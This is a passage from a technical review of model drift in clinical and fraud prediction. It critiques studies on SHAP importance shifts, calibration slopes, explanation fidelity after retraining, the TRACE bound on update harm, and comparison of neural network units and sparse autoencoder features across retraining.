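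To see whether variables had changed in importance, the researchers ran a five-fold cross-validation within each month and averaged the absolute SHAP values. These values therefore describe new models trained on that month's patients, not the fixed XGBoost model. The importance of age and of the operation's urgency fell in late 2017 and again in the summer of 2018, when performance also dropped. In early 2019, when the mix of operations also changed, the importance of the "weight of the intervention", meaning how many procedures the patient had and of what kind, suddenly rose.

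The paper treats changes in variable importance as a sign of drift that mirrored the loss of performance, but it measured performance on the fixed models and importance on the monthly ones, so the two lines on the chart describe different models. A new mix of operations could have altered both, and so could chance, because a month had about 2,600 operations and, at the average death rate, about 70 deaths. Each monthly model learned the effects of 18 variables from fewer than 60 deaths.

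The researchers plotted all five folds, which gives some idea of the noise. But the models for any two folds share three-quarters of their training patients, so the spread between folds understates how much models from two separate months would differ by chance. Calculating the fixed model's attributions every month would have isolated the effect of new patients, and running the monthly models on the same set of patients would have isolated the change in the models. Resampling a single month would have shown how large a change could arise by chance.

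### Changed weights and changed risks

Even a difference well beyond the resampling control doesn't prove that patients' risks have changed. A model that is too simple for the data learns different weights from different patients. Suppose the risk of death is 5% at ages 50 and 65, and 20% at age 80. A straight line fitted to patients aged 50 and 65 is flat, but one fitted to patients aged 65 and 80 rises by one percentage point a year. A model retrained on the older group therefore gives age a much larger weight, although the risk at each age hasn't changed. Penalties that keep weights small, which many developers use, can have a similar effect.

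A model can also keep working even when many associations have changed. When Liberski and colleagues fitted 37 characteristics together in their Silesian intensive care registry, 15 had associations with death that differed significantly between the five periods. Some of these, including shock and multi-organ failure, had shown no significant change when the researchers examined them one at a time.

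They then refitted the model on a growing run of periods and tested each version on the next period. For each test they estimated a calibration slope, which is 1 if the predicted log-odds have the right spread. The slopes ranged from 0.99 to 1.19. In the last period the intercept was −0.204, so the true odds of death were about 18% lower than predicted. They conclude that the old weights still applied and that only the overall level of risk had drifted.

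The slope can't support the first half of that conclusion, because it tests the weighted sum as a whole. For example, a model might start at a log-odds of −1 and add 1 for shock and 1 for cancer, so that it predicts a 50% risk for anyone with just one of the two. If the true weight of shock rises to 1.4 and that of cancer falls to 0.6, patients with shock alone have a 60% risk and those with cancer alone have a 40% risk. If the two groups are the same size, the calibration slope is still exactly 1 and the intercept exactly 0.

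Something similar may have happened in Silesia, where the unadjusted odds ratio for circulatory failure on admission rose from 2.99 to 4.80 between the first and last periods, while that for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46. Correcting the intercept would probably have been enough for a hospital that only needs to rank patients or forecast total deaths, but it would not have been enough for one that uses individual predictions for cancer patients.

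The registry study also doesn't measure staleness, because it didn't compare an old model with a fresh one on the same patients. The AUROCs in the four tests were 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795, but each figure comes from a different model and different patients. The rise could reflect more training data or patients who were easier to rank.

### Old explanations for a new model

Doctors may keep using an explanation they learned from an earlier version of the model, such as a list of the most important inputs. Evidence on how well such explanations last comes from a study of card fraud. Ozechi measured an explanation's fidelity by replacing its five highest-ranked features with typical values and recording how much the forest model's score changed. A larger change means that the model relied more on those features, so the explanation was more faithful.

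When Ozechi retrained the forest on all the data up to each of four later periods, the new forest's own explanations changed its score by 3.6% to 4.1%. The original forest's explanations changed it by 2.7% to 3.0%, and five random features changed it by about 0.2%. The old explanations kept 72% to 77% of the fidelity of the new ones. Ozechi tested both kinds of explanation on the same forest and the same transactions, so the gap reflects a difference between the forests.

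The gap doesn't necessarily reflect drift. It was already 25% in the first period and did not widen afterwards, although drift had more time to accumulate. An isolation forest chooses its splits at random, so a second forest trained on the original data might also have explained the first one imperfectly. Ozechi did not run that control. The gap may be mostly the result of using any other forest's explanation, even one trained on the same data. Either way, staff should get new explanations with every new version of the model.

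Ozechi argues that the inputs drifted in these data but their relationship to fraud stayed constant. Two tests support this. A random forest trained on the early data ranked later transactions about as well as earlier ones, and a classifier trained to distinguish early from late transactions did no better when given the fraud labels.

Neither test proves that the relationship was constant, since a non-significant result may only mean the test was too weak. Fewer than one transaction in 20 was fraudulent, so knowing the label could improve the classifier's accuracy only slightly, even if fraud had changed greatly. The ranking test would also miss a change that lowered every transaction's odds of fraud by the same factor. The fixed isolation forest became worse at finding fraud. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent with the share of frauds it flags,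 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi attributes the decline to the changed inputs, but a changed relationship could have contributed.

### A limit on the harm from replacing a model

A new version may do worse on the kind of patient the old one served well. *TRACE*, a 2026 paper by Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, gives an upper limit on the change in a model's expected loss on the old population when a new version replaces it. It assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in both periods. The limit is the sum of

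- each model's generalization gap, the difference between its loss on its own training sample and its expected loss on the population that sample came from
- a model-change term, based on the average distance between the two models' outputs for the new patients
- a penalty for covariate shift, based on the distance between the old and new inputs and on how sharply each model's loss responds to small changes in them.

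The quantity of interest is the difference between the old and new models on the old patients, shown in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table. TRACE reaches it in three steps along the table's other sides, moving from old to new patients with the old model, then switching to the new model, then returning to the old patients. It adds the absolute values of the three differences.

The limit can be much larger than the real change. Suppose the older group's true risk is still 20%, but a small training sample leads the new model to predict 12%. On the old patients, the expected Brier loss rises by 0.0019. The three steps are +0.0225, +0.0032 and −0.0238, so even if each is known exactly, the limit is 0.0495, about 26 times the real change. The limit applies to improvements as well as harm, so a hospital can't use a large value to predict which will occur. A hospital that has kept its old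 patients' records and outcomes can run both models on them and measure the change.

TRACE is more useful for ranking candidate models when outcomes for the old population are not available. Anjidani and colleagues took 20 image classifiers trained on photographs, retrained them on sketches, and tested a simplified score on them. The score's rank correlation with the true harm was 0.94. At one chosen threshold for harm, it separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but a standard measure of the models' confidence did nearly as well (0.98).

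All their tests used artificial data or images. Two of the assumptions also fit clinical tables poorly. The relationship between records and outcomes often changes, and boosted trees violate the requirement that a small change in the inputs cause only a proportionally small change in the loss. A patient whose potassium is just above a tree's cut-off can get a very different prediction from one just below it.

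### Comparing the insides of neural networks

In a logistic regression, last year's weight for age has an obvious counterpart this year. A neural network's hidden units, the intermediate values it calculates between its inputs and its prediction, have no obvious counterparts after retraining. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units together with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every prediction the same. A layer of 256 units can be in any of 256! orders, a number with 507 digits, so unit 17 in one network has no particular connection to unit 17 in a retrained one. In many networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves every prediction the same. A retrained network may also spread over several units what one unit did before, in which case the original unit has no single counterpart.

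*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) shows that matching hidden units across networks can still recover some information about time. Guan trained separate networks on 35 successive periods of Reddit posts and 56 of Yelp reviews, with ten random seeds for each period. An algorithm then reordered the hidden units so that those with similar weights lined up. The networks clustered by random seed before the reordering and by period after it.

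Guan used the matched weights to divide each timeline into phases and tested every network on every other period, which extends the two-by-two design to dozens of models and datasets. Networks scored higher on other periods within their own phase than on equally distant periods outside it, by 0.027 F1 for Reddit and 0.006 for Yelp. But cutting the timeline into equal blocks worked almost as well. Differences in category frequencies also predicted performance across phases better than distances between weights did. For Reddit especially, much of the change detected from the weights was a prior shift, which could also have been found by counting the labels.

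Sparse autoencoders avoid the need to compare individual units. The analyst trains a second network to express the original network's hidden values as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature will correspond to a clinical concept. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, did this for a network that takes coded patient histories as input. One feature responded mainly to high troponin together with a high white cell count. But when they trained the autoencoder with three random seeds, only 21% of the features recurred. If most features change when only the seed does, a feature's disappearance after retraining is no evidence that the original network has stopped using the concept.

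Two features can involve the same clinical variables, so that both look like "kidney failure", and still respond to quite different patients. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, designed an autoencoder whose features each cover a few clinical variables and certain hours of an intensive care stay. They trained it with three seeds on the same network and paired the most similar features. In 77% of pairs, the two features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. But the correlation between how strongly paired features responded to the same patients was only 0.41. Between networks of different designs trained on the same data, the variables matched about as well, but that correlation fell to between 0.11 and 0.25.

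None of these studies tests how a clinical network's internal features change when a hospital retrains it over several years. Guan's data span years but come from websites, and Sainsbury and colleagues did not compare periods. Yeo and colleagues came closest. They applied a network trained on MIMIC-III, without changes, to patients of the same Boston hospital from 2014 to 2019. Its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.861 on the original data, but 440 of the 1,280 features were never selected, compared with 26 before. They did not train a second network on the later patients, so this shows only the effect of new inputs.

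For now, a hospital can learn more by comparing two networks' predictions for the same patients, since a predicted risk of 20% means the same thing in both and needs no matching. The set of patients should be broad, because two networks that agree on every patient tested may still respond differently to a new assay or an unfamiliar combination of results, as the models with the two kidney markers would.
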